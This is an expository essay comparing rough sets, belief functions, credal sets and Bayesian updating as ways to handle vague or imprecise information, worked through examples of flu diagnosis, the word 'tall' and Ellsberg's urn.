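The interval widens as the doctor knows less, as we would want. The price of the called-off bet falls at first, then jumps to 1 when the doctor knows only about headache and muscle pain. No combination of those two symptoms rules flu out, so the bet can be won or called off but not lost. If the doctor knows only about headache, the bet is always called off and has no fair price. The average rough membership stays at 2/3 because it is the proportion of flu patients in the table, however we sort them into classes.

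The membership function therefore passes *nothing lost* and, because it is a complete probability function, *operations kept*. Whether it passes *nothing added* depends on what the doctor knows. If she has seen hundreds of patients with the symptoms of p2 and p5, and about half had flu, then 1/2 is a well-supported value for t. In the table, that value rests on only two people. One more patient with these symptoms but without flu would reduce t to 1/3, while the only change to the approximations of "flu" would be his addition to the boundary.

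Without any frequencies, someone might still set t to 1/2 on the grounds that there are two possibilities and no reason to favour either. Campagner and colleagues call the result the *pignistic* probability, which divides each mass equally among the members of its set. For flu it also gives 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. But if the doctor distinguishes influenza A from influenza B, the rule divides the doubtful mass of 1/3 among three possibilities, two of which are flu, and the probability of flu becomes 1/2 + 2/9 = 13/18, about 0.72. Couso and Dubois criticise equal sharing because its result depends on how finely the possibilities are divided.

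Another method, the plausibility conversion, divides the plausibility of each possibility by the sum of the plausibilities. Flu has plausibility 5/6 and no flu has 1/2, so the probability of flu is (5/6)/(5/6 + 1/2) = 5/8. The pignistic conversion is the only one that is linear, meaning that averaging two sets of masses and then converting gives the same result as converting first and then averaging, while the plausibility conversion is the only one that agrees with Dempster's rule for combining evidence. Both properties are attractive, but neither is evidence of how many of the doctor's doubtful patients have flu.

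### Learning that a rough event has happened

We can now test the claim by Xiao and Zang that a vague signal cannot support a conditional probability. Suppose the doctor learns that the next patient has flu, and we ask how probable it is that his temperature is very high. Both patients with a very high temperature, p3 and p6, certainly have flu, so "very high temperature and flu" has probability 1/3 whatever t is. Bayes' rule gives:

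p(very high | flu) = (1/3) / (1/2 + t/3) = 2 / (3 + 2t)

The conditional probability is 2/3 if none of the doubtful patients has flu and 2/5 if all of them do, so it lies between 2/5 and 2/3.

Cuzzolin (2021), in *Uncertainty measures*, gives a formula that finds the lower bound without using t. Writing P₋ for lower and P⁺ for upper probability, it is:

P₋(A | B) = P₋(A and B) / ( P₋(A and B) + P⁺(not A and B) )

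Let A be "very high temperature" and B be "flu". The lower probability of having both is 1/3. The upper probability of flu without a very high temperature is 1/6 for p1's symptoms plus 1/3 for the doubtful ones, which is 1/2. The lower probability of A given B is therefore (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/2) = 2/5. To get the upper probability, we apply the same formula to "not A" and subtract the result from 1, which gives 1 − (1/6)/(1/6 + 1/3) = 2/3.

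Before the doctor heard about the flu, the probability of a very high temperature was 1/3, and every function in her credal set now gives it a higher value. The probability of a normal temperature has fallen from 1/6 to 0. But she cannot say whether the probability that the patient has the symptoms of p2 and p5 has gone up or down, because it was 1/3 and is now anywhere from 0 to 2/5. Critics of credal sets object to exact probabilities turning into intervals in this way.

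The calculation also works for a vague word. Suppose John is equally likely to have any of the 71 heights from 140 to 210 cm, so the probability that he is over 190 cm is 20/71, or 0.28. Someone then says that he is tall, a word that clearly applies to 30 of these heights and is borderline for 11. The probability that he is over 190 cm is now between 20/41 and 20/30, or roughly 0.49 to 0.67. The listener can conclude that John is probably taller than she thought without knowing whether 175 cm counts as tall.

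This approach is old in statistics. *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026) credits Larry Wasserman with observing in 1990 that belief functions can generate sets of prior probabilities, for cases where a statistician can't specify a single prior accurately. The statistician updates each prior by Bayes' rule and reports the range of the results.

Xiao and Zang are right that the signal does not determine a single conditional probability, because it does not fix t. Their claim is also nearly true when a signal is very rough. If the doctor can ask only about headaches, "has flu" is possible for everyone and certain for no one, and the probability of a headache given flu can be anything from 0 to 1. But a Bayesian with a set of priors can learn from many rough signals between this extreme and a crisp signal.

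### Sets that describe a thing and sets that describe ignorance

Using the interval assumes that there is a fact the doctor doesn't know. Couso and Dubois distinguish two uses of sets. An *ontic* set is a precise description of a thing with several parts, such as the set of languages that a person speaks. An *epistemic* set contains the possible values of something that has only one true value, such as an interval of dates that includes a president's birthday.

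The set {flu, no flu} for the symptoms of p2 and p5 is epistemic, since any given patient either has the virus or does not. The range from 170 to 180 cm for "tall" is harder to classify. If the word has an exact limit that nobody knows, as epistemicists think, then the range is an epistemic set of possible limits, and the probability that John is tall is a single unknown number. If instead being borderline is a real status that a man of 175 cm has, then the range is an ontic set, which describes how people use the word.

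On the ontic reading, the two ends of the interval are exact probabilities of two different events. If all heights are equally likely, John is clearly tall with probability 30/71 and at least borderline tall with probability 41/71. The arithmetic is the same as before, but the interval no longer reflects uncertainty about the probability that John is tall, because no unknown probability lies between the two.

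Couso and Dubois show that the two readings also call for different ways of conditioning. For ontic sets, we keep only those that lie inside the event we have learned. If we treat "doubtful" as a real status, learning that the patient is a flu case leaves only the symptoms of p1, p3 and p6, and the probability of a very high temperature is exactly 2/3. Dempster's rule instead keeps every set that overlaps the event and removes the part outside it. The whole doubtful mass of 1/3 then goes to flu, and the probability of a very high temperature is exactly 2/5.

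These are the two ends of the interval we found with Bayes' rule. The ontic rule counts none of the doubtful patients as having flu, and Dempster's rule counts all of them. A doctor who does not know t cannot justify either number alone, so she should use the whole interval. Treating the masses as a belief function and applying Dempster's rule without asking what the sets mean would give a precise answer that the table does not support.

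### Accept, reject or defer

A doctor usually wants a probability in order to decide whether to treat a patient, send him home or order a laboratory test. *Decision-theoretic rough sets* use rough membership to make this choice, assigning each class of patients the action with the lowest expected loss. Yao and colleagues use decision theory to justify the probabilistic versions of rough set theory.

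Suppose that treating someone who does not have flu costs 5, sending home someone who does costs 10, and a test costs 2 for anyone. The right decision without a test costs nothing. If p is the proportion of a class that has flu, the expected costs are:

treat: 5(1 − p)

send home: 10p

test: 2

The expected loss from treating is no greater than that from testing when p is 3/5 or more, and the expected loss from sending the patient home is no greater than that from testing when p is 1/5 or less. Between these thresholds the doctor should test. For the symptoms of p2 and p5, p is 1/2, so the expected loss is 2.5 for treating, 5 for sending home and 2 for testing, and she tests. In general, the upper threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the loss from deferring to the loss from wrongly accepting, and the lower threshold is the ratio of the loss from deferring to the loss from wrongly rejecting.

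If a test costs nothing, the thresholds are 1 and 0. The doctor then treats patients only when flu is certain and sends them home only when it is ruled out, which gives Pawlak's original three regions. If a test costs 3, the upper threshold falls to 2/5 and she treats the doubtful patients without testing. If it costs 4, the thresholds cross and testing is never worthwhile. The boundary in this model therefore depends on the cost of testing, and a cheaper test would widen it without making the concept of flu any vaguer.

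If the doctor accepts some errors, she can act on much less information. When she knows only whether each patient has a headache, Pawlak's method cannot classify any of the six patients. But two of the three patients in each class have flu, and 2/3 is above the threshold of 3/5, so she would treat all six. The average loss is 5/3 per patient, compared with 2 for testing, although p4 and p5 get treatment they do not need.

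Allowing a fixed number of exceptions in each class would be simpler. Yao and colleagues describe *graded* approximations of this kind, but they give poor results in small classes. If we allow one exception, the symptoms of p4 count as sure signs of flu, because only one patient in his class does not have it.

These thresholds require a known p, which a doctor who knows only the approximations does not have for the doubtful class. Campagner and colleagues describe criteria that need only the bounds. Treating a doubtful patient costs between 0 and 5, sending him home costs between 0 and 10, and testing him costs 2. A doctor who looks only at the worst case will test, and one who looks only at the best case will not. If she gives the worst case weight w and the best case weight 1 − w, treating costs 5w, so she tests when w is more than 2/5. This replaces an assumption about how common flu is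 with a choice about how cautious to be, which she can at least make herself.

### When indistinguishability is only similarity

Everything so far assumes a partition. Milne reports that many of the good properties are lost in *proximity spaces*, where similarity need not be transitive. Researchers do not agree on how to define the lower and upper approximations, and he concludes that "nothing works well". Campagner and colleagues cite a count of more than 30 definitions of these approximations for covers alone.

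Suppose the three cups of coffee are equally likely, and the drinker can tell a from c but neither from b. If a set's lower probability is the probability of its lower approximation, Pawlak's rule and Xiao's core give different results. So does a third definition, which takes the union of all the groups of indistinguishable cups, {a, b} or {b, c}, that fit inside the set.

| Set | Pawlak's rule | Groups that fit inside | Xiao's core |
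|---|---|---|---|
| {b} | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| {a, b} | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| {b, c} | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| {a, b, c} | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

Xiao's core does not give lower probabilities, because it assigns the whole set {a, b, c} a value of 1/3 instead of 1. This is also less than the value it assigns to the subset {a, b}.

The middle column is incoherent, although it looks more reasonable. If {a, b} has probability at least 2/3, then c has at most 1/3, and by the same argument a has at most 1/3. So b must have at least 1/3, yet its lower probability is 0. Someone who used these numbers as buying prices would pay nothing for a bet on b, even though her other prices imply that it is worth at least 1/3 to her.

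Pawlak's rule still gives a belief function. Campagner and colleagues report that it does so for any relation in which every object is related to at least one object, and that the mass of a set is the proportion of objects that are related to exactly the members of that set. Here {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, b, c} each have mass 1/3. The lower probability of {a, b} is the probability that the drinker will be certain that the cup is a or b, which happens only if the cup is a.

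But these belief functions no longer describe the probabilities of the cups. We can assign all three masses to b, which gives b a probability of 1, although we assumed that it was 1/3. With a partition, every function in the credal set agrees with the known probability of each class, but with mere similarity, some functions contradict what the drinker knows about how the cups were chosen, so the set has lost information. She can still use the lower and upper probabilities to work out how likely she is to become certain.

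We can also repair the middle column with a method that Campagner and colleagues describe. For each cup, it starts from the smallest sets whose lower approximation contains that cup. Cup a has {a, b}, c has {b, c}, and b has both. The method divides b's probability equally between the two sets, so each gets a mass of 1/2. The result is a proper belief function. Hammond's larger state space would give the same function if b tasted weak exactly half the time, which is again an added assumption.

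## How a Bayesian learns from a vague statement

When the listener treated "tall" as a rough event, her probability that John is over 190 cm was an interval, because she had no way to decide which borderline heights count as tall. A Bayesian who wants to keep a single probability function can instead condition on the remark itself, which is an ordinary event even though "tall" is vague.

Suppose John is 170, 175 or 180 cm tall, and a listener who thinks the three heights equally likely hears someone call him tall. From long experience of how people talk, she estimates the probability that a speaker would call a man of each height tall. She multiplies the prior for each height by this probability, then divides each product by their sum, 0.5, to get her new probabilities for John's height.

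| Height | Prior | Probability of "tall" | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 cm | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.07 |
| 175 cm | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.33 |
| 180 cm | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.300 | 0.60 |

The probabilities of "tall" need not add up to 1, because they concern three different men.

She now considers 180 cm almost twice as probable as before, so she has learned something without setting a cutoff for "tall". Xiao and Zang's rough set for "tall" does worse here, because all three heights are in its boundary and someone who knew only the two approximations could not favour one height over another.

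A Bayesian ignores a remark only if people would be equally likely to make it whatever John's height, and here they are nine times as likely to make it at 180 cm as at 170 cm. Xiao and Zang remark in a note that a Bayesian may regard vague information as infinitely imprecise and therefore give it zero weight in a numerical forecast. This treats the information like a very noisy measurement. In the usual model, with normal distributions, the weight of a measurement is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and the error variance, which shrinks to zero as the errors grow. The remark about John should get some weight because its probability depends on his height, but the objection is right to the extent that somebody has to supply the three probabilities.

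Dorr describes a language in which listeners respond in just this way. Two people search a jungle separately for fruit trees, and whoever finds one can only hoot or yelp. A hoot leads the other to shift credence towards trees with more fruit, and a yelp towards trees with less, but the shift differs only slightly between one number of fruit and the next. Dorr adds that if the listener knew exactly how the finder expected him to react, the two signals would come to divide the trees at an exact number of fruit. The smooth response is rational only because each is unsure about the other, so it comes from the listener's uncertainty about the speaker as well as from the signal.

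Dorr then lets the finder stay silent without hiding that she has found a tree. Silence misleads least in the doubtful cases, so it is evidence that a case is doubtful. For John, suppose that speakers call men of the three heights, from shortest to tallest, "tall" with probabilities 0.05, 0.2 and 0.85, and "not tall" with probabilities 0.85, 0.2 and 0.05. Otherwise they avoid both words. Hearing "tall" now raises the probability of 180 cm to 0.77. If the speaker avoids both words, the probability of 175 cm is 0.75.

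### Where the probabilities of a word come from

One way to derive the probabilities is to treat "tall" as having a sharp meaning that nobody knows. Frazee and Beaver, in *Vagueness is Rational Under Uncertainty*, analyse "Xena is tall" as the statement that Xena's height exceeds some threshold. Neither speaker nor hearer knows the threshold, so each can at best form a probability distribution over it from past uses of the word. The probability that a man counts as tall is then the probability that the threshold lies below his height. On this reading, the listener's figures of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 mean that she thinks the threshold has a 10% chance of being below 170 cm, a 40% chance of being between 170 and 175 cm, a 40% chance of being between 175 and 180 cm, and a 10% chance of being above 180 cm.

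"Tall" is vague by their definition because a hearer who accepts that Xena is tall may still be unsure whether someone two metres tall would count, whereas "taller than 1.8 m" leaves no such doubt. Every vague sentence is still true or false, and "tall and not tall" has probability zero if both uses share a threshold. The drawback is a commitment to a threshold that no investigation would reveal, which is very close to what epistemicists believe.

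In Frazee and Beaver's account, the distribution over thresholds comes from experience. Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman (2017) derive more of it from the assumption that speakers try to be informative. If the threshold were so low that nearly everyone counted as tall, a speaker would have little reason to call someone tall.

In a simplified version with John's three heights, "tall" may mean at least 170, 175 or 180 cm, with equal probability. The speaker knows John's height and either says "tall" or says nothing. She chooses each option with probability proportional to the credence that a literal listener who knew the threshold would then give John's true height.

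1. Silence leaves every height at 1/3. If John is 180 cm, the word "tall" gives the truth a credence of 1/3, 1/2 or 1 under the three meanings, so she says it with probability 1/2, 3/5 or 3/4.
2. If John is 175 cm, the corresponding probabilities are 1/2, 3/5 and 0, because under the strictest meaning the word would be false.
3. If he is 170 cm, they are 1/2, 0 and 0.
4. Averaged over the meanings, the probability of "tall" is about 0.17 at 170 cm, 0.37 at 175 cm and 0.62 at 180 cm.
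5. Bayes' rule turns these into posteriors of 0.14, 0.32 and 0.54.

Someone had to list the possible thresholds for "tall" and weight them, though no one had to know how often people call a man of 175 cm tall. These choices affect the result. If the listener rules out the meaning "at least 170 cm", the posterior for 180 cm rises from 0.54 to 0.69. Qing and Franke (2014) try to limit this freedom of choice with a model that predicts when people will apply an adjective, based on the statistics of a group they can see and on which use of the word communicates best. The model gives a testable source for the weights, at least for words like "tall" and for groups that everyone can see.

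### "Around 20"

Speakers are often unsure of the facts themselves. A speaker may think that a party had between 40 and 100 guests, most likely about 70. If she says "between 40 and 100", she is safe but leaves out most of what she believes. If she says "between 60 and 80", she will be wrong if there were 85. Égré, Spector and colleagues (2020), in *On the Optimality of Vagueness*, argue that "around 70" is better than either.

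In their model "around n" means "within some distance y of n", and the listener has a probability distribution over y as well as over the number. Her posterior for a number k is proportional to:

P(k) × P(y ≥ |n − k|)

After "around n", numbers close to n gain probability because more of the possible distances include them. If every whole number from 0 to 40 and every whole-number distance from 0 to 20 is equally likely beforehand, the posterior probability after "around 20" is 21/441 for 20, 11/441 for 10 and 1/441 for 0. After "between 10 and 30", it is 1/21, or 21/441, for each number in the interval and 0 for every other number. Both phrases give 20 the same probability, but "around 20" leaves about a quarter of the probability outside the interval from 10 to 30.

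Hearing "around n" raises the probability of a number nearer to n relative to one farther away, whatever the listener believed beforehand, as long as the listener gives some weight to distances that include only the nearer one. Hearing an exact interval leaves the relative probabilities of the numbers inside it unchanged.

To decide which phrase a speaker should use, Égré and colleagues measure how far the listener's resulting distribution L is from the speaker's distribution S, using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

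D(S, L) = sum over k of S(k) × log( S(k) / L(k) )

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and infinite when the listener excludes something the speaker thinks possible. In their example the number lies between 0 and 8, and the speaker has excluded only 0 and 8 but is 96% sure that it is 3, 4 or 5. "Between 3 and 5" would wrongly exclude 1, 2, 6 and 7. "Between 1 and 7" is the narrowest safe interval, and it gives the listener a credence of 3/7, about 0.43, that the number is 3, 4 or 5. "Around 4" raises that credence to 0.52, and its divergence is lower even though it fails to exclude 0 and 8. The vague phrase is therefore better here on a Bayesian calculation.

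The model fits some uses badly. A teacher who knows that 19 children came may say "around 20 children", even though she is certain the number was not 20. Égré and colleagues suggest that speakers find round numbers easier, but they leave a formal treatment for later. The model also assumes that the speaker and listener start with the same probabilities, which Égré and colleagues admit is seldom true.

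They do not need a true value of y, because the listener's calculation uses only her distribution over y. They therefore conclude that "around" has a flexible meaning that no precise expression can replace. Fuzzy logic would give the same posterior if each number had a suitable degree of being "around 20" and the listener multiplied her prior by that degree. *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (Le Mouël, Courtillot and colleagues, 2026) claims that probability quantifies uncertainty about facts but cannot formalise the imprecision of concepts, for which it turns to fuzzy logic. This claim is weakened if Zadeh's degrees and the probabilities of a word can lead someone interpreting a remark to the same posterior.

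### When nobody has the figure 0.5

The weak point of the height calculation is the listener's estimate that a speaker would call a 175 cm man "tall" half the time. Few people could justify choosing 0.5 over 0.45. Suppose she is confident only that the probability is between 0.3 and 0.7.

| Probability of "tall" at 175 cm | Posterior for 170 cm | Posterior for 175 cm | Posterior for 180 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
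| 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.53 |

The posterior for 180 cm can now be anything from 0.53 to 0.69, so the result is again an interval. Treating the remark as a sharp event moved the imprecision from the word's boundary to the probability that someone would use the word. How much this matters depends on the purpose. The expected height varies only from 177.4 to 178.1 cm, which is too little to matter to a tailor, but a bet on 180 cm at a price of 0.6 could be good or bad.

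A Bayesian might reply that the listener has an exact credence but cannot report it. The philosopher Isaac Levi distinguished credences that are definite but imprecisely measured, which are compatible with Bayesian ideals, from credences that are indeterminate, which are not. Lassiter defends the first view of cases like the listener's in *Representing credal imprecision* (2020). He argues that people follow intricate grammatical rules they cannot state, so failing to state one's credences is no evidence of lacking them. This is a fair answer to the argument from hesitation alone. But it does not show that the listener's experience supports 0.5 rather than 0.45, and *nothing added* tests for that support.

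### Probabilities of probabilities

Lassiter mainly proposes putting a probability distribution over the uncertain figure. Suppose the listener thinks 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 are equally likely as the probability of "tall" at 175 cm. For a single remark, only their average of 0.5 matters, so the posteriors are again 0.07, 0.33 and 0.60.

The spread does matter once the listener gets more evidence. If she hears the speaker call another man tall, and then measures him at 175 cm, the higher figures become more credible. Their probabilities change from 1/3 each to 0.20, 0.33 and 0.47, and the average rises to about 0.55. The next time this speaker calls a man from the same population tall, the posterior for 180 cm will be 0.58 instead of 0.60. A listener who had been certain of 0.5 would have stayed at 0.5. A single probability function can therefore distinguish a firm 0.5 from a shaky one by how each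 responds to new evidence. Some philosophers think only sets of probabilities can represent a further consideration, the amount of evidence behind a credence.

The obvious problem is that the new weights also need justification. If the listener cannot justify 0.5, she probably cannot justify giving exactly 1/3 to each of three figures. Leonard Savage made two objections of this sort in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). The first is that averaging over the second layer still gives a single probability, which is then used in the way people had objected to. The second is that if there is a second layer, it is hard to see why there should not be a third, and so on without end.

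In the example, suppose she is sure only that each of the three weights lies between 0.2 and 0.5. The average can then range from 0.44 to 0.56, and the posterior for 180 cm from 0.58 to 0.63. This interval is narrower than the original one, from 0.53 to 0.69, only because she has accepted limits on the weights. Without those limits, it would be exactly as wide as before. I. J. Good, a statistician who used such hierarchies for decades, accepted that judgements become vaguer higher up the hierarchy but thought that this usually mattered less. That is true in this example, which makes the regress harmless in practice but does not end it.

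The regress is a threat only if the first figure describes no real quantity, or one that nobody could estimate. If the figure is the share of English speakers who would call a 175 cm man tall, a researcher could estimate it by asking a few hundred of them. The second layer is then an ordinary probability about an unknown quantity, like the share of doubtful patients who have flu. The corresponding figure is harder to estimate for an analyst's statement that a new drug will be a blockbuster. The listener would need a record of how often analysts have said such things about drugs that went on to sell well or badly, and she may find few comparable cases.

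### Lindley's argument

Some Bayesians hold that probability, whatever its difficulties, is better than the alternatives. One of them, the statistician Dennis Lindley, wrote in 1987 that probability can do anything that fuzzy logic, belief functions or upper and lower probabilities can do, and do it better.

Lindley's 1982 argument starts with a person who gives a number to each uncertain event and receives a penalty that depends on the number and on whether the event happens. Suppose the penalty is the square of the difference between the number and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A doctor who gives 0.6 to both "this patient has flu" and "this patient does not have flu" receives a total penalty of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whichever is true. Giving 0.5 to both would have reduced the total to 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, again whichever is true. Lindley generalised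 this to a wide class of penalties, including ones for conditional judgements. He found that anyone whose numbers cannot be improved on in this way must be using probabilities, or numbers that a fixed formula converts into probabilities.

The theorem is a strong reason not to use Zadeh's rules for flu, where a laboratory test will settle whether someone has it. But two of its assumptions limit its use in this dispute. It requires a single number for each event, and a defender of credal sets denies that the evidence always supports one. It also requires the event to turn out true or false, so it covers "John is 180 cm tall" but not "John is tall" when he measures 175. The theorem also doesn't help the listener choose between 0.3 and 0.7, because both lead to coherent probabilities.

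### Believing that a man of 175 cm is tall

The calculation based on the remark gives probabilities of heights, so it does not determine what credence someone should have that John is tall when she already knows that he is 175 cm and knows everything else that might be relevant.

An online debate over whether to be a Bayesian centered on this kind of case. A friend says that humanity will be extinct in 100 years. A critic of Bayesianism asked whether humanity would count as extinct if our descendants had engineered themselves into a new species, or if everyone had chosen to be frozen to await revival. The critic argued that if the friend never considered these possibilities, no fact determines whether the sentence includes them, so there is no true-or-false proposition to have a credence in.

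A defender replied that a Bayesian can include a hidden variable for what the sentence means. The words, the context and the friend's later explanations are evidence about that variable, but some uncertainty may remain even for someone who knows the whole physical state of the world. The defender compared this to a simple model of a gas in which the velocities of the particles depend on a temperature. Learning every velocity would greatly narrow the estimate of the temperature but leave some spread.

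The reply is mathematically sound. A probability function can include a variable that no observation settles, and Frazee and Beaver's threshold is such a variable. But no bet on the threshold can ever be settled, and Lindley's penalties cannot be computed, so the usual arguments that credences must be probabilities are not available. Other participants advised asking the friend for a more precise statement, which is sensible if the friend has one to give.

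Dorr explains why a middling credence may misdescribe the case. A respondent can see that a glass is between 60% and 70% full. If asked whether it is at least 65% full, she should say "I don't know". If asked whether it is "pretty full", the same answer would mislead, since the questioner would conclude that she could not see the glass properly. This difference would be hard to explain if her hesitation in both cases were a credence of 0.5.

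Hartry Field proposed in 2000 that regarding a claim as indeterminate means having little credence in both it and its negation. Someone certain that John is 175 cm tall, and that this height is borderline, gives credence 0 to both "John is tall" and "John is not tall", but 1 to "John is tall or not tall". Field takes credence in a claim to be the probability that it is determinately true, so these credences form a belief function. If John is equally likely to be 165, 175 or 185 cm, and only 175 is borderline, the credences in "tall" and "not tall" are 1/3 each. Field's account distinguishes the two glasses well, but it gives every borderline case the same 0, so "tall" gets no more credence for a man of 179 cm than for one of 171 cm. Field later gave up the principle that "tall or not tall" must hold for a borderline man.

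Stephen Schiffer concluded instead that there are two kinds of partial belief. Ordinary partial belief expresses uncertainty and obeys the probability axioms, while vagueness-related partial belief involves no sense of missing information and violates them. If a man is a middling case of both "tall" and "heavy", and the two are unrelated, Schiffer thinks it right to believe to degree 0.5 that he is both, rather than the 0.25 that multiplication would give. Cases that mix uncertainty and vagueness are a problem for this division. Suppose a coin toss has decided whether the man behind the door is 175 cm or 185 cm tall. A listener's partial belief that he is tall should reflect both the coin toss and the vagueness of "tall", so it belongs wholly to neither kind.

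Nicholas J. J. Smith accepts degrees of truth and identifies a degree of belief with the expected degree of truth. For the man behind the door, this is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. The result is an ordinary probability when nothing is vague, since every degree of truth is then 0 or 1. With vague statements, Smith's degrees of belief can break the probability axioms. Under Zadeh's rules, for example, "tall or not tall" is true only to degree 0.5 at 175 cm, so its expected degree of truth is also 0.5, whereas the axioms require 1. Lindley's argument does not count against this, because it assumed that outcomes are only 0 or 1. When outcomes are degrees, penalising distance from them favours expected degrees of truth.

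Dorothy Edgington also accepts degrees, which she calls *verities*, but she gives them the structure of probabilities. The verity of "A and B" is the verity of A multiplied by the verity of B on the supposition that A. Averaging several probability functions always gives another probability function, so someone who is unsure of the measurements and averages verities over them keeps to the axioms throughout. For a man known to be a middling and unrelated case of "tall" and "heavy", the four accounts give:

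| Account | Tall | Not tall | Tall and heavy | Probability axioms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field | 0 | 0 | 0 | broken |
| Schiffer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | kept only for ordinary uncertainty |
| Smith | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | kept only where nothing is vague |
| Edgington | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | kept |

Edgington objects that taking the smaller of two degrees ignores too much. A ball that is clearly red and a middling case of "small" is surely a better example of "red and small" than one that is middling in both respects, yet the rule gives each 0.5. Her own rule gives the first ball 0.5 and the second 0.25.

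Her structure also explains the paradox of the heap. Let the verity of "tall" fall evenly from 1 at 180 cm to 0 at 170 cm. The claim "it is not the case that a man of 180 cm is tall and a man of 179 cm is not" then has verity 0.9, and so do the nine similar claims for the heights below. The ten shortfalls of 0.1 add up to 1, which is just enough for these nearly true premises to lead to the conclusion that a man of 170 cm is tall, which has verity 0. This diagnosis is attractive, and it doesn't need exact verities as long as each step is small. But it gives no reason to think that a man of 175 cm is tall to degree 0.5 rather than 0.45, so exact verities still add something to what the neighbour knows about John.

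## The case for using sets of probabilities

A Bayesian can learn from a vague remark with a single probability function, provided that someone can supply the numbers. Defenders of credal sets think that evidence often supports no particular numbers. Their standard example comes from Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). An urn contains 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a marble at random, and each of these bets pays $100 if it wins:

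| Bet | Wins on | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 |
| II | blue | between 0 and 2/3 |
| III | red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
| IV | blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III. If r, b and y are the probabilities of the three colours, someone who maximises expected winnings prefers I to II only if r > b, and IV to III only if b + y > r + y, which means b > r. No probability function satisfies both conditions.

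A Bayesian who sets b at 1/3 could reply that both choices are ties, which people may break as they like. But if II and III pay $101 and someone still prefers I and IV, the first preference requires b to be below 0.330 and the second requires it to be above 0.339, so no value of b fits both.

The interval for blue comes from the same calculation as the doctor's interval for flu. The state space is the three colours. The description of the urn gives probabilities for red and for "blue or yellow", but not for blue and yellow separately. If we treat blue and yellow as indistinguishable, the lower approximation of "blue" is empty and the upper approximation contains blue and yellow. These approximations have probabilities 0 and 2/3, the same bounds that imprecise probabilists assign to blue. "Red" and "blue or yellow" are definable and have exact probabilities, and these are the events that people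 choose to bet on. Anyone can see which colour has been drawn, so blue and yellow are indistinguishable only in what people know about their proportions.

The possible numbers of blue marbles in the urn correspond to 61 values from 0 to 2/3. Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, points out about a similar urn that the values in between are also compatible with the evidence. For example, a coin toss might have decided whether to put in 30 blue balls or 31.

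Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, defends the common choices by allowing any option that is best according to at least one probability function in the set. Bet I is best if b is below 1/3 and bet II if it is above, so both are allowed, and the same holds for III and IV. People may then choose between the allowed bets by comparing their worst cases. The lowest expected payoff is $33 for I and $0 for II, and $67 for IV and $33 for III, which favours I and IV. If someone has to make both choices together, this method no longer favours I and IV, because that pair pays $100 whatever the colour, and so does II with III.

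Ellsberg described the people who choose I and IV as deliberate and orderly. He thought they act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, without actually expecting the worst. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein offer a less flattering explanation, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet may have an advantage, and people may be suspicious of the urn for the same reason. If they suspect that blue is scarce when the prize is on blue, and that yellow is scarce when it is on red or yellow, both choices make sense with precise probabilities. The choices would then be a mistake when nobody could have rigged the urn. Experiments have often found this pattern of choices, though a few suggest that it is rarer than most people assume. Such experiments can show that a single probability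 function does not describe what many people do, but they cannot show that those people are right.

### Weight and balance of evidence

Keynes noticed that new evidence may make a claim more or less probable, but either way it gives us "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". He called this the *weight* of the evidence. The philosopher James Joyce contrasts it with the *balance* of the evidence, which is how strongly the evidence favours one side.

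Suppose one coin has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses and a second coin has never been tossed. The evidence is balanced in both cases, so a precise Bayesian will normally give heads a probability of 0.5 for each coin. Someone using a credal set can assign a narrow range around 0.5 to the first coin and the full range from 0 to 1 to the second.

The Bayesian replies that a firm credence of 0.5 changes less with new evidence than a shaky one. If she starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely, seeing the next toss land heads raises her credence in heads from 0.5 to 0.67 for the untested coin, but only to 0.505 for the tested one.

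Stability can even distinguish cases that intervals do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three tennis matches imagined by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin. In the table below, the credence in a second win assumes that a spectator with no information treats every chance of winning as equally likely, and that a much better player wins nine matches in ten.

| What the spectator knows | Credence that the first server wins | Credence that she wins again, after one win |
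|---|---|---|
| The players are equally good | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Nothing about either player | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| One is much better, but not which one | 0.5 | 0.82 |

The intervals for the last two matches are nearly the same, 0 to 1 and 0.1 to 0.9. A set containing only 0.1 and 0.9 would describe the third match better, but Levi requires a credal set to include every weighted average of its members, so it must also contain every value in between.

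Stability is no reason to prefer betting on the tested coin, because both bets have the same expected value. Defenders of sets consider this a defect, but a Bayesian may consider it correct for a single toss. She can even have a reason to prefer the untested coin. If she may watch one toss before picking a side for the next, she wins with probability 0.67 using the untested coin, compared with 0.505 using the tested one.

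The width of an interval is not a good measure of weight either. Lyon imagines an urn of 100 balls, 30 of them black and the rest red or blue. When a friend tells a listener that between 30 and 60 are blue, her interval for blue narrows from 0–0.7 to 0.3–0.6. A more trustworthy friend then convinces her that the first was lying, and the interval returns to 0–0.7, even though she now has more evidence than she started with.

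### Suspending judgement

Someone who knows nothing about a coin may want to suspend judgement about how it will land. The philosopher Franz Huber has a measure of how far the evidence is silent on a claim X, which in terms of lower probabilities is:

silence(X) = 1 − P₋(X) − P₋(not X)

In Ellsberg's urn, the lower probability of blue is 0 and the lower probability of not-blue is 1/3, which leaves 1 − 0 − 1/3 = 2/3 assigned to neither. With a single probability function this remainder is always 0, as if the evidence always bore on every question. The simplest Bayesian reply is that a credence of 0.5 already amounts to suspending judgement.

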